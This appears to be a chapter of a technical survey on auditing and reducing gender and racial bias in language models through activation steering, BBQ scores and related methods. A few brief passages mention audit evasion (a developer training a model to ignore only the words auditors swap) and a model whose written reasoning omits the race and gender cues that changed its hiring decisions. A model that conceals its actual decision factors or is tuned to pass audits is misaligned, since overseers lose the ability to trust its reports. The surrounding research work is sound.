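Φ<sub>A</sub> is the model's average output, such as the predicted chance of bad credit, when every application names group *A*. Auditors call this measurement a black-box test because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

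The test covers only the words the auditor thought of swapping. In the 2025 study that produced the gender vector described earlier, Cyberey and colleagues asked Qwen-1.8B what job a person with a given first name does at a hospital, with no other hint of gender in the prompt. Feminine names moved the activations towards the female end of the vector, and masculine names moved them towards the male end. The healthcare titles whose frequency differed most between the two groups were "nurse" and "doctor". Nobody can list every cue of this kind, and a developer who knows which words auditors swap can train a model to ignore only those words.

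In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) change the gender signal inside the model without changing the text.

### The white-box sensitivity audit

The auditor first establishes how the bank will use the model, states which concepts the output should or should not depend on, and writes prompts that match the intended use. None of these steps needs access to the model. A credit score should not depend on gender, so the audit tests for invariance. The same procedure could also test whether a decision depends on something it should, such as university admission on grades, though Cyberey and colleagues leave that to future work.

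The auditor then removes the explicit markers, for instance by setting the gender field of every application to "unknown", and uses the weighted method described earlier to extract a vector at one layer. The texts used for extraction don't have to be about credit. For gender, the researchers used sentences that ChatGPT wrote based on common stereotypes. For race, they used texts in two dialects, African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English.

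Even without explicit markers, an application may carry some gender signal. The audit measures this signal relative to the average activation on neutral texts, *h̄<sub>o</sub>*, subtracts it, and adds a chosen amount:

$$\rho_x = (h_x - \bar h_o)\cdot \hat v, \qquad h_x' = h_x - \rho_x\,\hat v + \lambda\, v$$

Here *v̂* is the direction with length one, and *v* is the same direction rescaled. In the earlier two-number example, with *h* = (2, 1), *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8) and a neutral average of (0.5, 0.25), the existing signal is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5*v̂* from *h* gives (1.1, −0.2), which has the same component along *v̂* as the neutral average, 0.5. This is the setting operation described earlier, so at any given λ every application carries the same amount of gender signal.

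The rescaling gives λ a meaning. For each text in a validation set, the researchers compared the projection ρ with the score *s*, the model's probability of answering "female" minus its probability of answering "male":

$$v = k\,\hat v, \qquad k = \left|\frac{\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}}{s^{+}-s^{-}}\right|$$

The plus signs mark the 90th percentile among texts that the model classifies as female, and the minus signs mark the 10th percentile among those it classifies as male. If the projections at these points were 5.4 and −5.4 and the scores were 0.9 and −0.9, *k* would be 10.8/1.8 = 6. Setting λ to 1 should then match the signal in a text whose subject the model classifies as a woman with complete certainty, and setting it to −1 should match the signal for a man.

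The auditor runs every application at eleven settings, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and fits a straight line to the outputs. The slope of that line is the sensitivity score. It estimates how fast the output changes along the vector:

$$S(x) = \nabla f(h_x)\cdot v$$

where *f* stands for the layers after the intervention. The model passes the invariance test if the average score is close enough to zero:

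$$|\bar S| \le \varepsilon$$

If the predicted chance of bad credit fell steadily from 50% at −1 to 40% at 1, the score would be −5 points. The gap between the two ends is twice the score, which matters when comparing the score with a black-box gap. Whether a model passes depends on the threshold ε, but Cyberey and colleagues give no value for it. They also do not report scores for random directions of the same length.

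### Four simulated decisions

The researchers tried the audit on three general models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, and added a specialised model for three of the four tasks:

| Task | Decision | Concept | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial | Convict or acquit; life sentence or death penalty | Race | Saul-7B (law) |
| Credit | Good or bad credit risk | Gender | Fin-Llama3 (finance) |
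| Admissions | Admit an applicant to a university or not | Gender, race | None |
| Medical | Answer to a medical exam question | Gender, race | Med-Llama3 (medicine) |

In admissions and medicine, both kinds of test mostly found differences of less than one percentage point. Cyberey and colleagues included these tasks to show that steering does not produce a high score everywhere. The tasks also partly make up for the missing random directions. However, the sign of such small scores is unreliable. For race in admissions, Llama scored −0.15 with one vector and +0.25 with another. The highest score there was 1.44, for gender in Ministral, where swapping names gave 0.52.

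### The credit task and the check with names

The credit task uses 1,000 profiles of German bank customers, each with 20 variables such as savings and credit history. It measures risk as the probability of the answer "Bad" divided by the combined probability of "Good" and "Bad". For Llama, naming the applicant's gender produced a gap of −0.69 points, meaning women appeared very slightly less risky than men. Steering gave a score of −5.11.

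To check whether the effect appears without the vector, the researchers left the activations unchanged and added first names to the profiles, without stating a gender. The vector might have created the effect by changing the activations in a way that no real application does. The researchers took the names from US birth records and grouped them by the share of girls among the babies given each name. This measure of how feminine a name is comes from the records rather than the model, so the results could differ from those obtained with the vector.

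| Model | Gender named | Steering, stereotype vector | Steering, identity vector | Most gendered names only | Names about 90% one gender or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −1.78 or −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

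Two tables in the paper assign the same pair of Qwen values in opposite ways. The identity vector comes from texts that people wrote to reflect their own racial identity or to portray a different one, with the writers' gender recorded.

In all four models, the effects of names had the same sign as the steering scores. Fin-Llama3 gives the best evidence, because stating the gender made women look riskier, while steering and names both made them look less risky. As expected, a name's projection onto the steering vector also correlated with the share of girls among people with that name, at 0.70 to 0.82.

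The agreement in size is less convincing. The score of −5.11 is a slope, so the gap between the male and female ends is about −10.2 points if the response is linear. The name gap of −4.26 would match the slope if the masculine and feminine names lay 0.83 units of λ apart. The researchers had the projections needed to check this, but they compare the raw numbers. Llama's gap also shrinks to −1.26 when slightly less one-sided names are included, although most people would still read a name that is 90% female as a woman's. The most one-sided names may also differ in the ethnicity, age and class they suggest. The check shows that indirect cues can reveal a bias that stating gender explicitly hides, but it doesn't confirm that −5.11 is the right amount.

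### Effects on other variables

If the gender vector also weakened the model's grasp of an applicant's credit history, part of the score would have nothing to do with gender. Cyberey and colleagues looked for this with the first-order Sobol' index, which measures how much of the variation in the output one variable explains by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

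To compute the index, one averages the model's output *y* over all applicants with the same value of variable *x<sub>i</sub>* and measures how much these averages differ. An index of 0.33 for credit history in Llama means credit history accounts for a third of the variance in the model's credit predictions.

With steering, that index became 0.34, and the indices of the top five variables changed by no more than 0.01 in any model. Stating gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07, so names disturbed the rest of the assessment more than steering did. Steering affected other variables more in admissions, where the index for grades in Ministral fell from 0.63 to 0.58 with one of the race vectors.

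The test can detect a vector that changes how much credit history affects the predictions, but it would miss one that makes every prediction more favorable by the same amount, because that leaves all the variances unchanged. Such a shift is the most worrying side effect because it would look exactly like sensitivity to gender. Steering along directions for unrelated concepts, such as general positivity, would help to rule it out.

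### Conflicting scores for a legal model

The judicial task comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The model has to decide a case in which the only evidence is a transcript of something the defendant said, either in AAL or in White Mainstream English. Cyberey and colleagues measured racial bias in the conviction rate in four ways. They swapped the dialect, named the defendant as Black or white, and steered with two race vectors, one from dialect texts and one from the identity texts. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants:

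| Model | Dialect swapped | Race named | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The results for Saul-7B, the model trained on legal texts, are the hardest to interpret because one vector suggests a very strong dependence on race, the other suggests a moderate one, and naming race reverses the sign.

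All eight steering scores are positive, so an auditor can place some trust in their sign. But the outside check that worked for credit mostly fails here. The credit check used names as an indirect cue in the text, and this one uses dialect. The effect of dialect matches the sign of the steering scores only in Saul. In the other three models, defendants who spoke AAL were convicted slightly less often.

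The size of the scores is much less reliable. The two scores for Saul differ by a factor of more than four, and Cyberey and colleagues note that the vectors come from different layers and have different scales. They suggest extracting the vectors from texts closer to the audited task and finding a better way to scale them. The vectors may also encode different things. Tweets in AAL and their translations into White Mainstream English probably differ in formality as well as dialect. A vector taken from them could make a defendant sound more casual, and a model might convict casual speakers more often regardless of race.

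The researchers argue that the disagreement between the vectors and the prompts counts against black-box testing, because naming race and swapping dialect give very different results while the two vectors mostly agree. They add that the models often linked a dialect sentence with a different group from the one on its label, and that this probably explains the conflict. This could explain why swapping the dialect gives an unexpected sign, but not why convictions fall when the prompt states that the defendant is Black, since the group is then not in doubt.

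A likelier reason is that models treat stated and implied race differently. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* found that language models' explicit statements about African Americans differ from their associations with African American English. If Saul has learned in training to avoid harsh judgements when a prompt mentions race, naming race could lower convictions while implying it raises them, and both results would be correct for their kind of input.

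For Saul, an auditor could report that convictions depend on race, because the gap of −14.70, measured without steering, violates the invariance requirement. The auditor could add that an internal race signal seems to have the opposite effect. It would be wrong to report that Saul convicts Black defendants 20 points more often, because the only test that neither stated race nor changed the activations found a gap of 2.91.

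### From sensitivity to discrimination in use

A sensitivity score describes what would happen if the internal signal changed. Real applicants experience a difference only if something in their applications changes that signal. To a first approximation, the two parts multiply:

$$\text{gap} \approx \bar S\,(\bar\lambda_A - \bar\lambda_B), \qquad \lambda_x = \rho_x / k$$

λ<sub>x</sub> is the position of an unsteered text on the audit's own scale, and the bars denote averages over each group. Under this formula, the two scores for Saul need not conflict. The dialect gap of 2.91 would follow from the score of 19.66 if the dialects lay 0.15 units apart on the first vector, and from the score of 4.62 if they lay 0.63 units apart on the second. The audit already computes ρ for every text, so the check would cost almost nothing. A large score with nearly identical positions would mean that the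 model could discriminate along this route but hardly does so on these inputs.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how far demographic details shift models' internal estimates of a user's expertise. They built a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and their opposites, then added only a demographic detail to professional questions. The main text reports that race and gender shifted these estimates while the reading level of the answers barely changed, but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The evidence is better for income, which also affected the answers.

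Steering the expertise signal changes hiring decisions. In a task with 111 CVs, Gemma-2-2B hired 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when Fuentes and Mueller steered it towards expertise and 24.8% when they steered it away. But a shift in the signal harms no candidate if it is too small to change a decision. To show discrimination, the study needs to measure, for the same applicants, both how much the signal shifts with gender or race and whether that shift changes decisions.

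Mortgage decisions give a clearer example of a model that is sensitive to race but shows no racial gap in approval rates. In *Fair Outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but steering along the average difference between the groups' activations could reverse nearly all decisions at some layers.

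Tripathy and Buckmann produced the reversals with 5 to 40 times that average difference, though. The names alone produce a difference of about the average size, and at that size the decisions were equal. The reversals therefore show a weakness that someone could exploit, which the paper also demonstrates in two other ways. A second language model found prompts that biased the decisions without openly asking for bias, and fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer had a similar effect. Regulators have good reason to care about this weakness, but it doesn't show that applicants are treated unequally today.

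Their results also show a problem with summarising sensitivity as one slope. In Gemma, pushing applications with white-associated names towards the Black average changed many decisions, while the reverse push changed few. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern. A straight line from −1 to 1 would average the steep and flat halves and hide this asymmetry.

Cyberey and colleagues define gender bias as a difference in predictions that may or may not be harmful, depending on context. They warn that auditing only gender or only race can miss bias against people who belong to more than one group. A model could treat women and Black applicants fairly on average and still disadvantage Black women.

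### Causal mediation

An older method avoids the problem of unrealistic pushes by using only internal values that the model produces on real text. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. Given the opening "The nurse said that", the model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. The total effect of the change is

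$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To find which parts of the model carry this effect, the researchers split the effect into indirect and direct parts. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the component the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the component at its value for "nurse". The indirect effect covers both factors in the approximation above, since it depends on how much a real change of wording changes the component and how much the output changes as a result.

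The effect was concentrated in a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The bias clearly came from training, since the average total effect on sentences about professions was 112 in that model and 0.12 in a version with random weights. However, the method needs pairs of texts that differ in a known cue, so like the black-box test, it depends on the auditor's choice of words.

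### Race subspaces

Steering assumes that a race vector extracted from one kind of text means the same in another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, put a similar assumption to the test. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct applicants whose names suggested their race and searched for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry this information. To check a candidate subspace, they replaced its contents for a target applicant *t* with those of a source applicant *s*:

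$$H(t)' = P^{\perp}H(t) + P\,H(s)$$

*P* keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, and *P*<sup>⊥</sup> keeps the part outside it. If the subspace holds only race, the decision should be the same as if the first applicant had the second applicant's name. With a subspace of 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, the two decisions matched in up to 85% of cases in university admissions and 84% in hiring.

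The subspace from admissions partly carried over to hiring, where averaging its contents across races reduced the researchers' measure of racial inequality from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, the intervention cut the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points, so the model admitted almost nobody. When the prompt stated race explicitly, the intervention did no better than averaging the entire activation. Nguyen and Tan conclude that even a slight change to the task may change how the model represents race.

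Cyberey and colleagues respond that their vectors work across several tasks even though they come from unrelated texts. The credit results support this for gender. For race, the evidence is mainly that two vectors give scores with the same sign in the judicial task, but this could also happen if both had picked up the same unwanted concept. An auditor should therefore repeat the steering with the prompt in another format, because a score that depends on whether the profile is a list or a paragraph is weak evidence of how the model treats applicants.

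### Following stereotypes from representation to output

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can show what a model associates with gender without requiring an auditor to choose a decision to test. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters, so that they knew exactly what its training data contained. They trained an SAE on each of the model's eight layers and used 665 short prompts to match the features to eleven themes. Some features responded almost only to "male", while features for "female" were usually tied to another theme, such as family or marriage.

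This pattern fits the novels, but the prompts may have contributed to it. "His wife", for example, carried the labels for marriage, female and male, so a feature that responded to it would seem to link the three. Mahran and Simbeck did not steer the features, so the results describe associations without showing whether the model's output depends on them.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) follows stereotypes from internal representations to the model's answers in English, Spanish and Dutch. It does the same in Turkish, except for the last step, removing single features. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was given a description of a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab by phone and asked who was uncomfortable with the phone. When the text did not make this clear, the model answered "grandfather" in three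 languages and declined to guess only in Turkish.

The researchers trained a probe at every layer to tell correct answers from stereotyped ones. To estimate each layer's influence on the answer, they used attribution patching:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(\ell) \approx \nabla m \cdot \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}\big)$$

*m* measures how strongly the model prefers the correct option. One activation comes from an input that should lead to a correct answer, and the other from an input that should lead to a stereotyped one. The formula has the same form as the sensitivity score but replaces the steering vector with the difference between these two activations, which come from real inputs.

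In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the probes worked best in or near the middle of the network, but the influence peaked at the final layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. Part of that gap is expected, because whatever decides the answer must be present in the last layer. The probes may also have detected answers that contradict the text rather than stereotypes as such. The result still matters for choosing which layer to audit, because Cyberey and colleagues choose the layer where the vector best separates the two groups, and the decision may depend more strongly on the concept at another layer.

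Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed single SAE features that responded differently to stereotyped answers than to other answers. Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across English, Spanish and Dutch, and none had similar effects across social categories such as age, disability and gender identity. Removing features selected for disability stereotypes increased the measured bias in Llama with one set of SAEs, reduced it in Gemma, and had almost no average effect with two other sets. A feature that responds differently to stereotyped answers therefore doesn't necessarily promote the stereotype, and an audit in English is weak evidence about the same model's decisions in Spanish or Dutch.

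### What access an auditor needs

A black-box test needs only permission to send prompts and read answers, preferably with the probabilities of the possible answers. For the sensitivity audit, Cyberey and colleagues assume white-box access, which they define as full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. But their procedure only reads activations at the candidate layers, adds a vector at one of them and records the output. It estimates the slope from these outputs, without gradients. A company could offer these operations through a restricted interface without handing over the weights, although the auditor would have to trust that the interface runs the same model as the product.

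The researchers who looked inside models here used ones with public weights or trained their own. An outside auditor needs the developer's cooperation to look inside a closed commercial model. The amount of computation is a smaller obstacle. Running 1,000 credit profiles at eleven strengths takes 11,000 short predictions, compared with 2,000 for swapping "male" and "female".

An auditor without internal access can still do better than swapping those two words. The name test gave most of the same signs as steering without using a vector, including the reversal in Fin-Llama3. Internal access is most useful for deciding which cues to try. If steering produces a large score but the usual word swaps show no effect, the auditor can look for names, dialects or life histories that move the signal in the same direction, then test whether they change decisions in ordinary use.

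## Reducing social bias by steering

A developer who finds that a model's decisions depend on gender or race may want to reduce that dependence by steering. Most studies measure success with a single bias score, but the score can fall for different reasons. Ideally, the model starts treating people from different groups equally and still uses facts about a group when a question depends on them. But the score can also fall because the model declines to answer questions it could have answered.

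### What a bias score measures

Most of these studies use the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of about 58,000 multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. The earlier question about a grandfather and grandson booking a cab comes from it. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is some version of "can't be determined". In the other half, the text gives enough information to answer, and the right answer sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

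BBQ has a separate score for each half, and Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, write them as

$$s_{\text{answerable}} = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1, \qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

Here *n*<sub>named</sub> is the number of answers that name a person or group, and *n*<sub>biased</sub> is the number of those that fit the stereotype. A score of 0 means no preference, and a negative score means a preference against the stereotype. Naming anyone is wrong on an ambiguous question, so 1 − accuracy is the share of these questions where the model names someone.

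Suppose a model names someone in 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and chooses the stereotyped person in 60 of those. After steering, it names someone in only 20 and chooses the stereotyped person in 15:

$$0.8\left(2\times\tfrac{60}{80}-1\right) = 0.40, \qquad 0.2\left(2\times\tfrac{15}{20}-1\right) = 0.10$$

The score falls by three quarters, although the model still chooses the stereotyped person three times out of four when it answers. Declining is correct on these ambiguous questions. But if steering also makes the model decline questions whose answer is in the text, the score on ambiguous questions won't show it.

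### Steering with features for bias and politics

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of whether SAE features can reduce bias. The researchers took 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, and steered each one at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical research questions held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Within it, the effects on bias and political answers were mixed:

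| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple perspectives (0 to +5) | Overall bias score | about −3% |
| | Age bias | −17% |
| | Disability bias | −7% |
| Gender bias awareness (−5 to +5) | Gender bias | +10% |
| | Age bias | +13% |
| Anti-abortion stance (−5 to +5) | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs (−5 to +5) | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |

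These seem to be percentage points, since the study describes a drop from 25% to almost zero as a 25% decrease.

The multiple-perspectives feature gave the best result. It tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories and left accuracy about the same, while a similar feature for neutrality slightly reduced accuracy. Steady accuracy is some evidence against hedging, but the study gives a single accuracy figure for ambiguous and answerable questions, so gains on the ambiguous ones could have offset losses on the answerable ones.

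The researchers chose the features by the texts that activate them, but those texts were as unreliable a guide to the output here as they were for the personality features. The gender feature activates on discussions of gender bias. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model completed a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered both "he" and "she" versions. With the feature at +5, it wrote only "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. Turning up the feature made gender more prominent, which may be why the gender bias score rose, but this doesn't explain the larger rise in age bias.

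The immigration feature is probably weak for a similar reason. It fires on the claim that foreigners take jobs from native workers, which people discuss whether they support or reject it. The anti-abortion feature represents a position, and political positions tend to occur together in text. Prompts about abortion also shifted the model's answers about immigration. When Durmus and colleagues prompted the model to support abortion rights in general, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when they prompted it to oppose abortion. That gap is wider than the one from the anti-abortion feature, so the spillover may come from the model's associations between political views rather than from a faulty feature. Either way, a developer could not have predicted the spillover by reading the texts that activate the feature.

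### Vectors for particular biases

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, computed a separate vector for each of eight BBQ categories in Mistral 7B. Each vector came from 300 pairs of BBQ questions with different answer letters filled in, one less stereotyped than the other. The vector is the first principal component of the differences in activation, meaning the line along which they vary most. The researchers chose the layer and coefficient on separate questions and compared steering with three other methods, including these two:

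| Method | Average BBQ accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Instruction to be fair | 61.1% | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Steering | 65.0% | 46.8% |

Steering did best on both measures, but the alternatives were weak. The fine-tuned model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it is little evidence of what careful fine-tuning could achieve.

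The BBQ figures also combine ambiguous and answerable questions. If accuracy rose by 40 points on the ambiguous questions and fell by 14.4 on the answerable ones, the average would still rise by 12.8 points, about the gain that Siddique and colleagues report. Their vectors also raised the share of non-stereotyped answers on the CLEAR-Bias benchmark by 8.3 points on average. One of its questions asks whether a homosexual or a heterosexual couple made wedding guests uncomfortable. A model that always blamed the heterosexual couple would get a perfect score on this question without treating the couples equally.

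The first version of *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) introduced steering vector ensembles, which average several of these vectors:

$$v_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

Using one averaged vector for all prompts is convenient, but averaging weakens whatever the individual vectors don't share. An ensemble that averages eight perpendicular vectors of equal length pushes along each one at only an eighth of its original strength. Whatever the vectors have in common stays at full strength. For vectors from BBQ, that could be a preference for "can't be determined", which is an option in every category. The final version omits the ensembles and lists combining vectors across categories as future work.

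Li, Song and colleagues tested vectors of this general kind for hedging. They took the average difference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers and removed that direction from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, counting two that combine race with another attribute. The answerable score moved closer to zero in only four. Dividing the ambiguous score by the share of questions where the model named someone gives its preference when it did answer:

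| Category | Ambiguous score | Share naming someone | Preference when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.42 → 0.07 | 92% → 82% | 0.46 → 0.09 |
| Age | 0.34 → 0.10 | 98% → 65% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.08 → 0.07 | 85% → 49% | 0.09 → 0.15 |

For physical appearance, nearly all the improvement comes from a weaker preference. For age, about half comes from hedging. For religion, the preference became stronger, but the lower answer rate hid this.

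The model also hedged where it should have answered. In a test on 1,500 answerable questions from six categories, steering changed 20.8% of the answers to "unknown". On religion questions it changed 83%, and accuracy fell from 48% to 8%. Li, Song and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test, and the steering was strong enough to cut MMLU accuracy from 54.5% to 31.8%. Hedging accounted for more than half of the change in score in only 17% of 99 settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of vector reduced the score on answerable questions in all six categories tested but hardly changed how often the model answered.

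Their alternative builds the direction from gradients, which show how a small change in the activation affects the score the model gives to each option:

$$w \propto (I - \hat g_U \hat g_U^{\top})(g_A - g_S)$$

*g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>S</sub>* are the gradients for the anti-stereotyped and stereotyped options, and the first bracket removes the part that would also affect the "unknown" option. On new questions, the share of "unknown" answers changed by 0.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the contrastive vector. The share of stereotyped answers fell by 1.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the contrastive vector. The direction therefore avoids hedging but removes little bias. Gradient directions without the first bracket did about as well.

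### Steering only when a detector finds bias

A fixed vector also changes answers that were already fair. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, therefore trained a linear probe to detect when the model is about to give a stereotyped answer. Their method adds the vector *v* only if the probe's estimate that the answer will be unbiased is below one half:

$$a' = \begin{cases} a + v & \text{if } \sigma(w\cdot a + b) < 0.5 \\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

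The vector is the average difference over 110 pairs of BBQ questions with answers filled in. The "unbiased" answer in their example is "not enough information", so the vector points towards hedging by design. The detector has to restrict it to the questions where hedging is right:

| Model | Method | BBQ accuracy | Ambiguous score (× 100) | Answerable score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 71.0% | 13.6 | 2.5 |
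| | Vector always on | 62.2% | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| | Vector with detector | 90.2% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 62.2% | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| | Vector always on | 59.8% | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| | Vector with detector | 73.4% | 3.8 | 5.0 |

When the vector is always on, Llama's score on ambiguous questions is nearly perfect, but its accuracy drops by nine points, as expected if the model hedges too much. With the detector, accuracy reaches 90%. Half of the questions are answerable, so the model must get at least 80% of those right and can't be hedging on most of them.

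These figures probably overstate how well the detector works. Its training and validation data included 58,492 BBQ examples, as many as the whole benchmark contains, so it had probably seen most of the test questions. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 points in any of the six models, so the detector seems to have little effect on answers to unrelated questions.

The method mostly improves when a model answers that it can't tell, and the evidence that it makes treatment more equal is weaker. The answerable score barely changed in these two models. CrowS-Pairs has no neutral option and compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. The models initially favored the stereotyped sentence in 68 to 71% of pairs, and the method lowered that share by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

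### Training the intervention to balance answers

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, used reinforcement learning to train the intervention on the model's decisions, instead of taking it from differences between texts. Their method, Direct Steering Optimization, rescales and shifts the numbers in an activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b)$$

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Training finds *a* and *b*, and the user can later set the strength λ from 0 to 1. Training uses ambiguous questions, such as which of two people is the doctor. For each occupation, the method checks whether the model gives stereotyped or counter-stereotyped answers more often. It then gives the more common kind a reward of −1 and the other kind +1, which pushes the two towards equal frequency. A penalty keeps the number of changes small, and a limit on KL divergence keeps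 the steered model close to the original.

The bias measure is the gap between the rates of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, averaged over occupations without regard to sign. The researchers tested language models on questions about whom a pronoun refers to. The published accuracy must leave out "don't know" replies, because in one case the two figures add up to 145%. The last column therefore multiplies accuracy by the share of questions the model answered:

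| Model | Method | Bias | "Don't know" on answerable questions | Correct, out of all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 60.4% | 13.6% | 76% |
| | CAA | 34.1% | 30.9% | 55% |
| | Direct Steering Optimization | 5.9% | 45.6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 53.5% | 10.9% | 87% |
| | Direct Steering Optimization | 6.6% | 17.9% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 58.5% | 26.2% | 74% |
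| | Direct Steering Optimization | 26.9% | 26.5% | 73% |

The smaller Qwen model became less biased but also hedged much more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe this as a more cautious stance, but the share of answerable questions the model got right fell from three quarters to about half. The other two models lost much less accuracy on these questions. In Llama, bias fell by more than half with almost no extra hedging, which is the best evidence here that the method makes answers more balanced.

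Balance is still an odd goal for a question that the text doesn't answer. A model that guessed at random would have a bias of zero, but it would do better to say that the text doesn't give the answer. The measure makes more sense when the model has to choose.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Noise Out, Bias In* that steering can also add bias to diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text over many passes.

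### Hiring decisions

Hiring is a more direct test of equal treatment, because the model has to accept or reject each applicant. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate kept the gap in interview rates close to zero. When they added details about a real company, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the same instructions. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

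This did not appear in the models' written reasoning. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of four open models. They computed one direction for race and one for gender from the average difference in activations between groups in short synthetic texts, adjusting for how much each number in the activation normally varies. At every layer and token, they set the component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, using the setting operation described earlier.

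Moving activations to the midpoint rather than to zero matters because both groups' averages can be far from zero. If the averages were 40 and 44, moving an activation of 40 to the midpoint would change it by 2, while removing the component would change it by 40. In early trials, removing the components left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans also use projection to steer a model's predictions along a gender vector in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, as in their audit.

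After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from other texts. The directions therefore generalised better than Nguyen and Tan's race subspace, which failed when they reformatted the applications. The drop in MMLU accuracy ranged from 0.1 points in Mistral Small to 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, so a general reluctance to accept people does not explain the smaller gaps.

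A model can assess demographic groups differently even when it selects them for interviews at equal rates. In Fuentes and Mueller's hiring task, the internal signals that influence hiring differed between groups even where the decisions did not directly show it. Such a difference could begin to affect decisions when an employer applies a stricter hiring standard.

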